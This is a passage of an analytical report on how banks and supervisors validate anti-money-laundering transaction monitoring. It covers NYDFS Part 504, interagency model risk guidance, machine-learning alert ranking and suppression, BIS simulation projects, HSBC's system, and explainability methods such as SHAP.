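The 2011 guidance was not legally binding. In 2016 the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) wrote similar practices into a binding rule, after investigations in which it blamed poor monitoring on weak oversight by senior management. NYDFS's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, usually called Part 504, covers state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, check cashers and money transmitters. These institutions must test their monitoring end to end, before and after they introduce it. The testing includes checks of the data and the logic behind each rule and, where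 relevant, model validation. Institutions must also keep checking whether their thresholds and assumptions still make sense.

The rule's most distinctive requirement is an annual certification, first due in April 2018. The whole board or one or more senior officers must certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the program complies. The institution must keep the supporting records for five years.

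NYDFS's original proposal was harsher than the final rule. An officer who filed an "incorrect or false" certification could have faced criminal penalties. The draft also prohibited banks from changing a monitoring program to reduce the number of suspicious activity reports, or because they had too few staff to review alerts. This would have prevented banks from adjusting their systems in response to large numbers of false positives, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016). NYDFS dropped both provisions. It replaced the prohibition with a requirement that banks document any weaknesses that need material improvement and what they are doing about them, according to Skadden's *NYDFS Finalizes Rule to Regulate Transaction Monitoring, Filtering* (2016).

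The prohibition would have been hard to enforce fairly, because a bank can make the same software change for a good reason or a bad one. It might justifiably raise a threshold because its samples showed nothing of interest near the old one, or it might raise it only because it is short of analysts. By requiring records, NYDFS at least gave its examiners a way to ask for the reason.

Recor (2021), in *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations*, saw very little difference between the proposal and the final rule. But removing the criminal clause surely made a large difference to the person signing. Even without that clause, having to sign personally gives an officer good reason to insist on testing. It also gives the officer a reason to leave every old rule switched on, since they are much more likely to have to defend removing a rule than keeping one.

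### Permission to experiment

Banks that wanted to try machine learning faced a similar problem. If a bank ran a learned model alongside its old rules and the model found 50 suspicious customers the rules had missed, the bank had found a better method, but it also had evidence of weaknesses in its existing program.

In December 2018, FinCEN and four banking agencies said in a joint statement that supervisors should not criticize a bank merely because a pilot project failed. A pilot that exposed gaps in a bank's AML program would not necessarily lead to supervisory action either. For example, if an artificial intelligence system identified suspicious activity that a bank's existing processes had missed, the agencies would not automatically assume that those processes were deficient.

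The phrases "not necessarily" and "not automatically" left examiners a good deal of discretion. The bank would still have to report the 50 customers, and an examiner could still conclude that it should have found them sooner. Even so, the Bank Policy Institute said the statement led some banks to explore machine learning trained on labeled past cases. The statement did not settle how a bank should validate such a model when it wanted to switch off the old rules.

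### What the agencies clarified in 2021

The American Bankers Association had been asking for guidance on how model risk applied to AML compliance, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking Agencies Provide Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2021). The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies responded in April 2021 with the interagency statement in which they acknowledged the lack of known outcomes. They stressed that the 2011 guidance did not have the force of law.

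Each bank could decide whether to classify an AML system as a model, and the agencies thought that a simple tool for flagging transactions above a certain value probably was not one. The law already required independent testing of a bank's AML program. Banks could use that testing to help validate a model, or use validation work in the independent testing, so they did not have to test the same thing twice.

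Banks could also make less important changes without revalidating the model, or revalidate only the parts affected. This mattered because launderers adapt, and a bank may need to respond quickly to a new kind of fraud. But the agencies did not define which changes were less important. The American Bankers Association suggested that altering a threshold was minor and needed only a high-level review. Such a change does not look minor in the example above, where moving the threshold from $25,000 to $30,000 would lose about 60 reports.

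The agencies let banks accept more alerts for the sake of coverage, but they gave no example of a bank giving up a little coverage to get rid of thousands of useless alerts. A cautious compliance officer would therefore have had little encouragement to reduce the number of alerts.

The agencies also said that the statement created no new expectations. Christian Larson advised banks to take this "with a grain of salt" (Larson, in *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance*). He pointed out that the same document describes prudent risk management of a monitoring system as involving periodic testing of its thresholds and independent validation of its method and effectiveness. A bank that called its system a tool instead of a model could therefore still have to do most of the work expected for a model.

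### What banks said was going wrong

With the statement, the agencies published the OCC's *Request for Information and Comment* (2021) to ask how well the 2011 principles worked for AML. Trade associations replied with several complaints. Some members of the Bank Policy Institute said examiners had directed them to apply the guidance "to the letter," although it was not binding.

One bank told the American Bankers Association that it had about 60 monitoring rules and that examiners expected it to validate each one. Other banks had to run new systems alongside old ones for six to twelve months or longer. Several bankers had delayed or abandoned changes because they were unsure whether the changes were important enough to require validation. Examiners were also inconsistent about what counted as a model. They told one bank that its sanctions screening was a model but its customer risk score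 was not. The opposite would make more sense under the 2011 definition, since sanctions screening essentially compares names with a list.

Members of the Bank Policy Institute found it hard to switch off rules that had produced very few reports, because someone might later say the bank had missed a case. They also spent time documenting whether their sanctions software would catch implausible spellings such as "N0Rth K0Re@." The Consumer Bankers Association (2021) warned that months of review could mean missed opportunities to report. It cited the 2020 surge in fraud against COVID-19 relief programs, which banks had to invent new ways to detect.

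Many smaller banks did not have these problems. The Independent Community Bankers of America (2021) said most of its members relied on regular reports of account activity instead of advanced models. It asked for information on how investigations had turned out, which would help banks of any size.

These complaints come from organizations that represent the banks under examination. In their letters, none of these organizations counted the delayed changes or estimated how many suspicious customers went undetected because of the delays. The letters also contain evidence against the complaints. A regional bank reported no delays. The American Bankers Association said the 2011 guidance had "worked well for 10 years" and wanted it explained rather than changed. The Bank Policy Institute acknowledged that the guidance suited systems that use complex statistics to decide what to flag. The complaint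 is therefore stronger for simple rules than for the learned models that were beginning to replace them.

The objection to long parallel runs is persuasive, however. A parallel run shows which version of a trading model predicts losses better, but for a monitoring system it produces only a list of cases that the two versions flag differently, and waiting a year does not show which version was right. A bank could get much the same list in far less time by running the new system on last year's transactions, as the American Bankers Association suggested. A live run would still help find faults in the data connections, but that should not take a year.

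### Why strict validation may be worth the trouble

Banks also argued that AML models needed less scrutiny because mistakes in them did less damage. According to the Bank Policy Institute, an honest error in a monitoring system is much less likely to affect a bank's finances than one in calculating its capital. That is probably true, and the 2011 guidance did tie the rigor of validation largely to the effect on the bank. But much of the harm from missing a launderer falls on other people, such as the victims of the fraud that produced the money, so the bank's own losses are a poor measure of how carefully it should check its models.

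Banks also have a reason to overlook faults that reduce the number of alerts. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that people who use a model are less likely to question results that suit them. Suppose a software update stops one branch's deposits from reaching the monitoring software, and the number of alerts falls by 5%. The drop looks like an improvement to an overworked AML department, and no customer will complain. An independent validator who traces the data from the branch to the software has a much better chance of finding the fault.

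The American Bankers Association, however, reported that none of the bankers it consulted could give an example of the additional reviews detecting a problem. The same bankers said their AML systems already underwent annual reviews and audits. Their experience is therefore a good argument against a second review that repeats the first, but it does not show that a bank could do without independent review.

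The Consumer Bankers Association wanted the agencies to publish criteria and automatically treat any model that met them as good enough. This would have made the rules more predictable, but a monitoring system could meet every criterion for years while missing most of the laundering at the bank.

The Bank Policy Institute's proposal to let banks introduce some tools before validating them was more promising. This makes sense for a new rule aimed at a new fraud, because if the rule is bad, analysts waste some hours on it and the bank switches it off. Removing a rule or raising a threshold is riskier, because the bank may never find out what it has stopped seeing. The agencies distinguished changes by their importance, but it might have been better to approve additions to monitoring quickly and check reductions strictly.

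The drawback is that rules would pile up, as they already were at banks that did not dare to switch any off. To retire a rule safely, a bank could first run it in the background for a few months and have analysts review a sample of the alerts that no other rule would have raised.

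## What machine learning changed in monitoring, and the price of fewer false alarms

A bank that is wary of switching off its old rules can keep them and use a machine learning model to predict which of their alerts an analyst would dismiss. Banks can also use models to search all their customers directly, look for unusual behavior, or trace money through groups of linked accounts. Banks and vendors promote all of these uses as ways to reduce false positives, but in reducing them, banks may also miss some launderers.

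### What goes into each kind of model, and what comes out

Ranking alerts changes monitoring the least. The bank trains a model on old alerts, labeled by whether analysts reported them. The model takes a new alert from an existing rule, along with facts about the customer and the account's history, and estimates the probability that the alert will lead to a report. The bank can use these probabilities to decide which alerts analysts read first. It can also automatically close every alert below a chosen probability, which the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* (2026) calls noise reduction. If the furniture importer's four cash deposits trigger a rule but the alert falls below that cutoff, no analyst reviews them.

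A supervised detection model scores every customer or transaction, whether or not a rule has flagged it. It is trained on both reported cases and ordinary activity, and it produces a new alert or a customer risk score. *Improving client risk classification with machine learning* (Reite, Karlsen and Westgaard, 2024) explores learned risk classes as a way to cut false positives. A bank can build one general model or several small ones, each looking for one kind of laundering. According to the Dutch association, a general model is better at finding suspicious combinations, such as cash deposits followed by transfers to a high-risk country. But it is harder to check whether a general model covers every risk, and harder to fix it if it doesn't.

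Anomaly detection needs no labels. In one common method, the isolation forest, the software picks a fact at random, such as monthly cash deposits, splits the customers at a random value, and repeats this until each customer is alone. The fewer splits it takes to isolate a customer, the higher that customer's score for unusualness. An unusual customer is not necessarily suspicious, and someone who has just inherited a house may score higher than a careful launderer. But the method can find a kind of laundering that no analyst has reported.

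Network analysis treats accounts as points and payments as lines between them. A graph neural network starts with a description of each account, then repeatedly mixes in the descriptions of the accounts that account exchanges money with. After two rounds, an account's score depends partly on its partners' partners. This could catch a launderer who pays $400 into each of ten accounts, too little to trigger any rule, if all ten then send the money to the same company. A simpler approach is to calculate facts about the network and give them to an ordinary supervised model, as in *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026). *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) describes a study of 500,000 flagged transactions at an unnamed bank in which such facts, including an account's distance from known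 illicit accounts, improved the predictions. Jensen and Iosifidis also note that the main limitation is that a bank only knows about payments to or from its own customers.

### A test on the alerts of Norway's largest bank

Few published studies use a large amount of real bank data. *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) uses data from the Norwegian bank DNB. It includes alerts from April 2014 to December 2016 and whether the bank's staff dismissed each one quickly, investigated it as a case, or reported it. The researchers added a random sample of transactions that nobody had flagged.

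The researchers calculated 1,767 variables for each transaction. All but 51 summarized the sender's and receiver's activity over the previous two months, such as the total amount in each currency and the largest cash deposit. The rest described the two parties, the transaction itself, and the outcomes of earlier alerts about them. The model was a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. The researchers trained it on transactions up to June 2016 and tested it on the following six months, because a bank has to use past cases to judge new ones.

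The test set contained 147 reported transactions, 2,410 that staff had flagged and then dismissed, and 2,410 ordinary ones. DNB's staff had checked all 2,557 flagged transactions. With the model's ranking, they could have found 95% of the reported ones by checking about 1,565 transactions, starting from the top. The researchers calculated a saving of 36% for finding 95% of the reported transactions and 51% for finding 80%.

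These percentages depend on an unusual benchmark. The researchers compared the model with a bank that accepts missing 5% of reports and therefore skips 5% of its alerts at random. But DNB's staff had found all 147 reported transactions, because a transaction counted as reported only if they had reported it. A manager deciding whether to use the model would instead weigh about 990 fewer checks against seven missed reports, or about 1,550 fewer checks against 29.

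The study also found that a model works better when its training data includes alerts that analysts dismissed. Some earlier models had been trained only on reported cases and ordinary transactions. When Jullum and colleagues trained their model this way, staff had to check 37% of the test set to find 95% of the reports, compared with 32% for the model trained on all three groups. Without examples of false alarms, the model gave high scores to anything that resembled an alert. Leaving out the ordinary transactions instead raised the figure to 45%. A bank that deletes its dismissed alerts therefore loses useful training data.

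The results do not carry over easily to a model that replaces the rules. The model scored a reported transaction above an unreported one 90.7% of the time, and above a dismissed alert 82.2% of the time. Half of the unreported transactions were dismissed alerts and half were ordinary transactions, so the model must have scored a reported transaction above an ordinary one about 99.2% of the time. That is a strong result with only 2,410 ordinary transactions, but among a million, an average of about 8,000 would score higher than a given reported one. The researchers expected slightly better results in real use, where ordinary transactions are far more common. They were probably right about the share of transactions that staff would have to check, but the number could be much larger than before.

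Rasmus Jensen and Alexandros Iosifidis, of Spar Nord Bank and Aarhus University in Denmark, have studied the same two tasks, sorting existing alarms and raising new ones. *Qualifying and raising anti-money laundering alarms with deep learning* (2023) describes their work with neural networks. Their review of the field shows how small the evidence base is. One US study covered 6,113 alarms, of which the bank had reported only 34, and another study had data on just 92 accounts. Because real transactions are confidential, Jensen and others built an artificial data set modeled on Spar Nord's, with 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions. *A Synthetic Data Set to Benchmark AML Methods* (2024) reports experiments suggesting that results on this data set carry over to the real world.

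### Results from invented banks

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, avoided the problem of unknown outcomes by using simulated customers and launderers. Its first experiment, *Project Aurora* (2023), covered payments among more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. Rules applied to one institution's data at a time found at most 25% of the launderers. Machine learning models found more than twice as many, and a graph neural network using data from all six countries found about 80%.

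The increase from 25% to 80% of launderers found came from both a better method and much more data. A bank acting alone would benefit only from the better method. False positives also fell further with more data, by about 40% for most supervised models within single institutions and by about 75% with data on a whole country's payments. When BIS encrypted or blurred the data to protect customers, the best arrangement still found about 75% of the launderers.

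BIS assumed that laundering patterns stay the same over time, that no data are missing, and that every scheme finishes within 14 days. It also wrote the schemes itself, so the models could train on perfect labels. BIS concluded that the approach needs real-world trials.

*Project Hertha*, which the BIS ran with the Bank of England, was larger and gave more modest results. Its artificial data covered 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, with 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts. The operator of the payment system, which sees payments between all the banks but knows less about each customer, found 39%. When the banks also used the operator's findings, they caught 12% more illicit accounts, or about 49% of the total. Models trained without labels were far less effective than those trained on confirmed cases.

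In Hertha, 1% of accounts were illicit and each system flagged exactly 1% of accounts, so a recall of 44% also means a precision of 44%. No bank should expect precision that high. In this report's opening example, only one customer in 1,000 is a launderer, so the same recall and the same rate of flagging innocent customers would give a precision of about 7%.

### What HSBC and Google have published

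HSBC and Google developed the best-known commercial system. It uses transactions, links between accounts and customer information to give each customer a risk score, instead of generating alerts from rules, according to FinTech Futures' *Google Cloud launches AI-powered AML offering for financial institutions*. HSBC started using it in the United Kingdom in the second half of 2021 and in Mexico and Singapore a year later, according to *HSBC*, a case study by the consultancy Celent.

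All the performance figures come from Google Cloud and HSBC. When it launched the product, Google Cloud (2023) said HSBC could detect two to four times more "true positive risk." HSBC's page, *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, gives the same range and adds that the bank has 60% fewer false positive cases. Google Cloud describes the reduction as 60% fewer alerts, which is nearly the same when almost all alerts are false. In 2025 Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, said the system led to more than twice as many suspicious activity reports as the old rules, four times faster (O'Donogue, 2025, *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*).

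If reports doubled while alerts fell by 60%, the share of alerts that led to a report rose fivefold, for example from 4% to 20%. That would be a much better use of analysts' time, but a bank can also double its reports by reporting more readily. The totals also don't show whether the new system misses customers the old one caught. A system that finds 200 suspicious customers where the old one found 100 might still miss 40 of those 100. Google sells the product and HSBC helped to develop it, so neither has much reason to publicize missed cases.

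### Closing 12,468 alerts

In the worked example, a bank with 1,000,000 customers has 20,780 alerts, of which 800 are about launderers. Suppose the bank adds a model to rank the alerts and closes the lowest-ranked 60% without review. It would close 12,468 alerts, including 40 about launderers.

| | Analysts review every alert | Bank closes the lowest 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 20,780 | 8,312 |
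| Launderers among them | 800 | 760 |
| Precision | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Recall | 80% | 76% |

The bank asks its supervisor to approve the change. It can prove that its analysts will have 60% less work, but it does not know about the 40 launderers. To check for missed launderers, its analysts review a random sample of 500 suppressed alerts and find none.

That result is weak evidence. Only one suppressed alert in 312 concerns a launderer, so a random check of 500 has about a 20% chance of finding none. If analysts recognize only half of the launderers they review, the chance rises to about 44%. Even if they recognize every one, finding none in a sample of 500 is consistent with as many as 73 launderers among the suppressed alerts, at the 95% confidence level.

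A bigger sample helps, but the bank then saves less work. It would have to review about 900 alerts for a 95% chance of finding at least one launderer. To estimate the number of launderers to within 50%, it would need to review about 3,500, more than a quarter of the alerts it wanted to stop reviewing. It could spread this work over several years, as long as neither the model nor the customers changed much in that time.

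The supervisor should therefore not treat a clean sample as proof that the change loses no cases, but it also should not refuse every change that loses one. The Dutch Banking Association considers a standard of "no SAR left behind" (SAR stands for suspicious activity report) unrealistic and says a new system should show a net improvement. This is reasonable because the old system already misses 200 launderers and nobody demands its removal.

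The net effect depends on how the bank uses the time it saves. Reviewing the suppressed alerts would find one launderer for every 312 reviews, so the analysts' time is better spent on any work with a higher yield. Reviewing unflagged customers at random would be worse, at one in about 4,900. But in the earlier example of a cash rule, lowering the threshold to $25,000 produced one report for every 25 extra alerts. Even if only one in ten of those reports concerned a launderer, that would be one for every 250 reviews, slightly better than the suppressed alerts. If the bank simply employs fewer analysts, it keeps the savings while the public bears the harm from the 40 missed launderers. A supervisor could reasonably require the bank to move some of the saved time to new detection work as a condition of approval.

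The supervisor also needs to know what kind of launderers the bank would stop catching. Losing 40 out of 800 is a 5% loss overall and lowers recall by only four percentage points. But suppose 50 of the 800 were moving the earnings of trafficked workers in small, regular payments, and 30 of those 50 are among the 40. The bank would then lose 60% of its detection of that crime. The Dutch association recommends checking that no single risk makes up a disproportionate share of the missed cases. Analysts have to sort these cases by hand, because an explanation of a low score gives little information about the behavior the model missed.

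A bank can test a suppression model without sampling by running it on several years of old alerts and counting how many it would have closed that in fact led to reports. This makes suppression easier to test than most changes to monitoring. However, the count doesn't show how many launderers the bank would have missed.

### The model learns what analysts reported

Jullum and colleagues chose to predict reports rather than crime because a bank's legal task is to identify suspicious transactions. Like any software trained on analysts' decisions, their model therefore also learns the analysts' blind spots.

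Changing the label does not solve this. A bank could train a model on internal escalations, reports or decisions to close an account, but the Dutch association warns that there is "no gold standard" and that labels from later stages are not necessarily more accurate. For example, a bank may close an account because the customer is expensive to monitor.

The old rules introduce a second bias, because they decided which customers analysts looked at in the first place. Jensen and Iosifidis set out when a model trained only on flagged customers can safely judge everyone else. Let *x* stand for the facts about a customer, *y* = 1 mean that the bank should report that customer, and *s* = 1 mean that the old system flagged them. Two conditions must hold:

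P(*y* = 1 | *x*) = P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *s* = 1), and

P(*s* = 1 | *x*) > 0 wherever P(*y* = 1 | *x*) > 0.

The first condition is that flagged customers are no more suspicious than unflagged customers with the same recorded facts. The second is that every kind of suspicious customer had some chance of being flagged. A fixed rule breaks the second condition. If the only cash rule starts at $30,000, a launderer who deposits $25,000 and triggers no other rule has no chance of being flagged. The model has no examples of such customers and can only extrapolate.

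Adding ordinary customers to the training data, as the DNB study did, fills the region with examples but labels them all innocent. That label is almost always correct in the worked example, where only 200 of the 979,220 unflagged customers are launderers. But those 200 are the launderers the old rules missed, and using this data trains the model to label them innocent.

Suppressing alerts can make monitoring worse each year. Nobody reviews the 12,468 closed alerts, so none of them leads to a report. If the bank then counts them as false alarms when it retrains the model, it treats all of the model's predictions about them as correct, including the 40 that were wrong.

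Random sampling breaks this cycle. If the bank sends a random 500 of the closed alerts to analysts, each closed alert has a 4% chance of review, so the second condition holds again for them. In training, each of the 500 should count about 25 times because it represents about 25 closed alerts. A single launderer in the sample then has considerable influence on the next version of the model.

The quality of the review matters as much as the size of the sample. Banks often check sampled cases more quickly, for example without contacting the customer, and the Dutch association cautions that the resulting labels are not equivalent to those from full investigations. It would be better to mix the sampled alerts into the normal queue unmarked, because analysts who know the model gave an alert a low score may review it less carefully.

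Banks can also look for labels that depend less on their own suspicions. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) found that models in the insurance industry could find most laundering cases even though they were extremely rare, and that the models performed best when the training labels included related types of fraud. Insurers have a financial reason to investigate fraud properly, so those labels may well be more reliable. But a model that relies on them could be weak at finding laundering that doesn't involve defrauding the insurer.

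### When customers and criminals change

A model's performance can decline even if nobody touches it. Customers take up new ways to pay, which specialists call data drift, and launderers change their methods. To detect the first, banks compare the data a model receives now with the data it received in training. A common measure is the population stability index. The bank divides customers into bands, for example by how much they use instant transfers, and compares the old share *e* in each band with the new share *a*:

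PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a* / *e*).

If the proportion of customers who use instant transfers heavily rises from 10% to 20%, the index is about 0.08. If instead all 1,000 launderers at the bank switch from cash to instant transfers while ordinary customers change nothing, the proportion rises only to 10.1%, and the index is about 0.00001. The index is useful for detecting a change in the bank's business or a broken data feed, but it barely moves when criminals change their behavior.

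Precision gives a better warning because the bank can measure it from analysts' decisions as they review alerts. If launderers abandon the methods a model was trained to find, fewer of its alerts will lead to reports. But if a new method appears alongside the old ones, precision stays the same while recall falls. Retraining helps only after someone has discovered the new method and reported enough cases. The Dutch association suggests retraining periodically, for example once a year, and using anomaly detection to look for new patterns in between, despite the extra false positives.

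Launderers also adapt to the monitoring. A learned model has no published limit to stay under, but a patient criminal could still open several accounts, try a different pattern in each, and continue with the ones the bank leaves alone.

A bank can test whether its system would catch a given laundering pattern by inserting invented examples into a copy of its data and counting how many the system flags. If it inserts 200 and the system flags 150, recall on those cases is 75%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The bank can calculate this without an analyst having to decide who is guilty. New tools make such test cases easier to produce, including *AMLgentex* (2025) and *Tide* (2026), which generates laundering data that researchers can customize.

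A test that uses simulated launderers is only as good as the simulations. Jensen and Iosifidis make this point about a study that added 25 simulated launderers to data from a Vietnamese bank and found some of them easy to identify. If the people who built the model also write the test cases, they will tend to include patterns they already thought of. If the bank also trains the model on those cases, the test measures only whether the model has memorized them.

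Project Hertha used a stricter design, in which BIS trained its models on seven of the ten types of laundering and kept the other three hidden for testing. Sharing the payment system's findings with banks improved detection of the hidden types by 26%, about twice the overall improvement, so a test on familiar patterns alone would have understated the value of network analysis. A bank could do the same by removing one known type of laundering at a time from its training data and checking how many of those cases the model still catches.

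A supervisor could go further and write the hidden cases itself. If several banks ran the same cases, it could compare their recall on equal terms, which it cannot do with the banks' own reports. It would have to replace the cases regularly, because a bank that had seen them could adjust its model to pass the test without getting better at finding real launderers.

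## What supervisors asked banks to explain

A supervisor can run hidden test cases through a monitoring model without knowing how the model works. But analysts who review alerts want to know why the model flagged a customer, and supervisors want to know whether anyone at the bank can explain it.

Explainability is the extent to which someone can truthfully and usefully tell a person why a model gave a certain output. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), written for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that works with supervisors, reviewed guidance on models and found that much of it implied explainability without naming it. The paper distinguishes explainability, which concerns why a model produced an output, from interpretability, which concerns how its inner workings produced it. The US standards agency NIST uses the two words nearly the other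 way round, so a bank asked for either should check what the examiner wants.

### One alert, five readers

Suppose a machine-learning model scores the furniture importer 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 because of its heavy cash use and foreign transfers. The bank reviews every customer who scores above 0.20. Different people may ask about the score for different reasons.

| Reader | What the reader has to decide | What would help |
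|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Whether the activity is suspicious | The payments behind the score, and how they differ from the importer's stated business |
| Validator | Whether the model works, and where it fails | How scores change across many customers, with access to data and code |
| Examiner | Whether the bank controls its model | Why the bank chose this model and this cutoff, with test results |
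| Police | Whom to investigate | What the importer did, with dates, amounts and names |
| Customer | Whether to dispute a decision | The reasons for it, as far as the law lets the bank give them |

The police have the least use for the model's output. An investigator can't use a figure like "0.40" but can use the dates of four cash deposits and the name of the company that received the wire. In France, a bank that reports a customer to Tracfin, the national financial intelligence unit, has to set out the analysis behind its suspicion, according to the consultancy Talan (2025). The analyst may report a customer for different reasons than those that led the model to flag it. For example, the model might have flagged an importer because of the cash deposits, while the analyst reports it because the foreign supplier turns out to have no premises. The bank should record the two sets of reasons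 separately, or it will later credit the model with what the analyst found.

Customers are the hardest group to give explanations to. A lender can tell a rejected mortgage applicant that it would have approved the loan if their average debt had been 15% lower. This is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change that would have altered the result. In anti-money-laundering, such an explanation would tell a launderer how to avoid the next alert. A bank is also not allowed to reveal that it has filed a report.

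The Monetary Authority of Singapore published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the principles ask financial institutions to let people inquire about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review. This process suits a refused loan, but it is harder to apply after an AML alert. A bank could still have a second person review the case, but it could not tell the customer everything that person found. Any legal rights customers have over automated decisions must allow for this secrecy.

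### How to divide a score between two facts

Banks often explain a score with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. The SHAP software method treats each fact about a customer as a team member and the score as the winnings.

In this invented example, the model uses only two facts about a customer, heavy cash use and foreign transfers. A customer with neither scores 0.02, the baseline. Heavy cash use alone gives 0.10, foreign transfers alone give 0.06, and both together give the importer's 0.40.

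How much of the score comes from cash depends on the order in which the software adds the facts. If it adds cash first, the score rises from 0.02 to 0.10, a gain of 0.08. If it adds cash after foreign transfers, the score rises from 0.06 to 0.40, a gain of 0.34. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

cash = ½ (0.08 + 0.34) = 0.21

transfers = ½ (0.04 + 0.30) = 0.17.

The two values add up to 0.38, which is exactly the gap between the importer's score and the baseline. For a model with *n* facts, write *v*(*S*) for the score when the model uses only the facts in a set *S*. The value of fact *i* is then

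φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other facts. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*.

Twenty facts have more than a million combinations, and the model that Jullum and colleagues tested on Norwegian alerts used 1,767 facts. Software therefore samples the combinations or, for models made of decision trees, uses a mathematical shortcut. It also has to replace each fact it leaves out, often with values from other customers. This can create customers who could not exist, such as a business with $38,000 in cash deposits but $5,000 in total deposits.

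### Two different models with the same explanation

Most of the importer's score comes from the combination of cash and transfers. If each acted separately, the score would be 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.14. The remaining 0.26 appears only when both are present. SHAP assigns half of that to each, so an analyst sees a contribution of 0.21 from cash, which alone would have added only 0.08.

A second model could work quite differently and produce the same explanation:

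| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Heavy cash use only | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Foreign transfers only | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shapley value of cash | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Shapley value of transfers | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With a cutoff of 0.20, Model B flags every restaurant and market trader that handles a lot of cash, while Model A flags them only if they also send money abroad. The explanation of the importer's score does not show this difference.

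Counterfactuals work better here. Without the foreign transfers, the importer would score 0.10 in Model A, below the cutoff, but 0.23 in Model B, still above it. Some software can also list interactions separately, but 1,767 variables form about 1.56 million pairs. A validator can look through the largest interactions, but an analyst with a queue of alerts can't.

Even a complete and accurate explanation does not show that the model is right. Suppose the model learned from years of defensive reports on businesses that handle cash. SHAP would give cash the same 0.21 whether heavy cash use indicated laundering or had only worried the analysts who wrote the reports. Explanations are more useful for finding factual errors. If an explanation lists foreign transfers but the analyst sees that all the payments went to a supplier in the next town, the bank has found an error in its data.

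Explanations also depend on the method that produces them. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) applied three methods to the same fraud model and the same online purchases, and listed the six most important facts for each purchase. Of the 111 facts available to the model, TreeInterpreter used 107 across all its explanations, SHAP used 89, and LIME used 34. LIME, which makes small random changes to a case and fits a simpler model to the results, gave the same fact as a reason in about 90% of purchases. TreeInterpreter's most common fact appeared in 45%.

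Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list further weaknesses: explanations can change drastically after a small change in the data, some look plausible but are misleading, and there is no agreed measure of whether an explanation is correct. A SHAP chart therefore shows an examiner how one method divides up the score, which is useful but falls well short of validating the model.

### The French supervisor's four levels

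ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, tried to match the depth of an explanation to its reader and to the risk. Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a discussion document for ACPR, proposed four levels:

| Level | Question | How a bank can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | What is the algorithm for, and how does it behave? | An information sheet, or a comparison of inputs and outputs |
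| 2. Justification | Why does it produce this result? | Simplified reasons, perhaps with a counterfactual |
| 3. Approximation | How does it work? | Methods such as SHAP, and an analysis of the model's structure and data |
| 4. Replication | How can the bank prove that it works correctly? | A line-by-line review of the code, all the data and the model's parameters |

The levels describe explanations, not models. A decision tree is simple enough to explain at level 4, but a bank can also explain it at level 1 by stating that it is a tree and listing the facts it uses.

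The document suggests levels for only one AML process, freezing the assets of people under sanctions. It suggests level 1 for the analyst who reviews an alert, level 2 for internal control and level 3 for an auditor. Its only example of level 4 is for the team that validates a model for calculating solvency capital. In transaction monitoring, a bank could meet level 4 by reproducing every step that led to the importer's 0.40 and still not know whether the importer launders money.

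The low level of explanation for analysts makes sense for sanctions alerts. In one of ACPR's two AML workshops, a financial institution presented a neural network that sent the most sensitive sanctions alerts straight to senior reviewers, which cut the junior team's work by about 10%. The reviewers' task was to compare the name in a payment with the name on a list, which they could do without knowing why the system had raised the alert.

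Transaction monitoring has no such list. In the other workshop, a banking group used a learned model to find suspicious customers whom its rules had missed. If the rules had raised no alert on a customer in the previous three months, the model's alert went directly to specialist reviewers. With the new system, the share of alerts that led to a suspicious activity report doubled. The group's data scientists used SHAP while building the model, but the compliance staff who had to decide what to do with alerts quickly found plain tables of SHAP values inadequate. After workshops with them, the group built a screen that still used SHAP but was easier to interpret and act on. These reviewers needed more than level 1, so the asset-freezing example is a poor guide to monitoring.

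The same banking group did not sample customers whom neither system had flagged, because its AI team thought it would need too large a sample to find a useful number of missed cases. The group had put considerable work into explaining its alerts, but it had no measure of how many suspicious customers it was still missing, and an examiner who asked only for explanations would not have noticed this gap.

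Dupont and colleagues also worried that reviewers might follow the algorithm even when it is wrong, because they may feel more exposed contradicting it than agreeing with it. They recommended that banks not let people write the algorithm's explanations, because an edited explanation might conceal a fault.

### What supervisors would accept instead

De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, had addressed opaque models a year earlier in *General principles for the use of Artificial Intelligence in the financial sector* (2019), a discussion paper with 17 principles, partly inspired by Singapore's. Under these principles, a firm should, where feasible, be able to show how the inputs contribute to a model's results overall, or how a single result tends to change when the inputs change. For the importer, the second kind of explanation would show that the score falls to 0.10 without the foreign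 transfers.

If a model is too complex to explain, experts in the field should periodically review its results. A firm may choose accuracy over explainability, but it must give good reasons, document them and obtain approval at the appropriate level. The supervisor expected more from firms whose models were important to customers or the business, or made decisions automatically. These expectations were separate from what it could demand by law, and the Dutch bank bunq later took the supervisor to court over how banks may carry out their AML checks.

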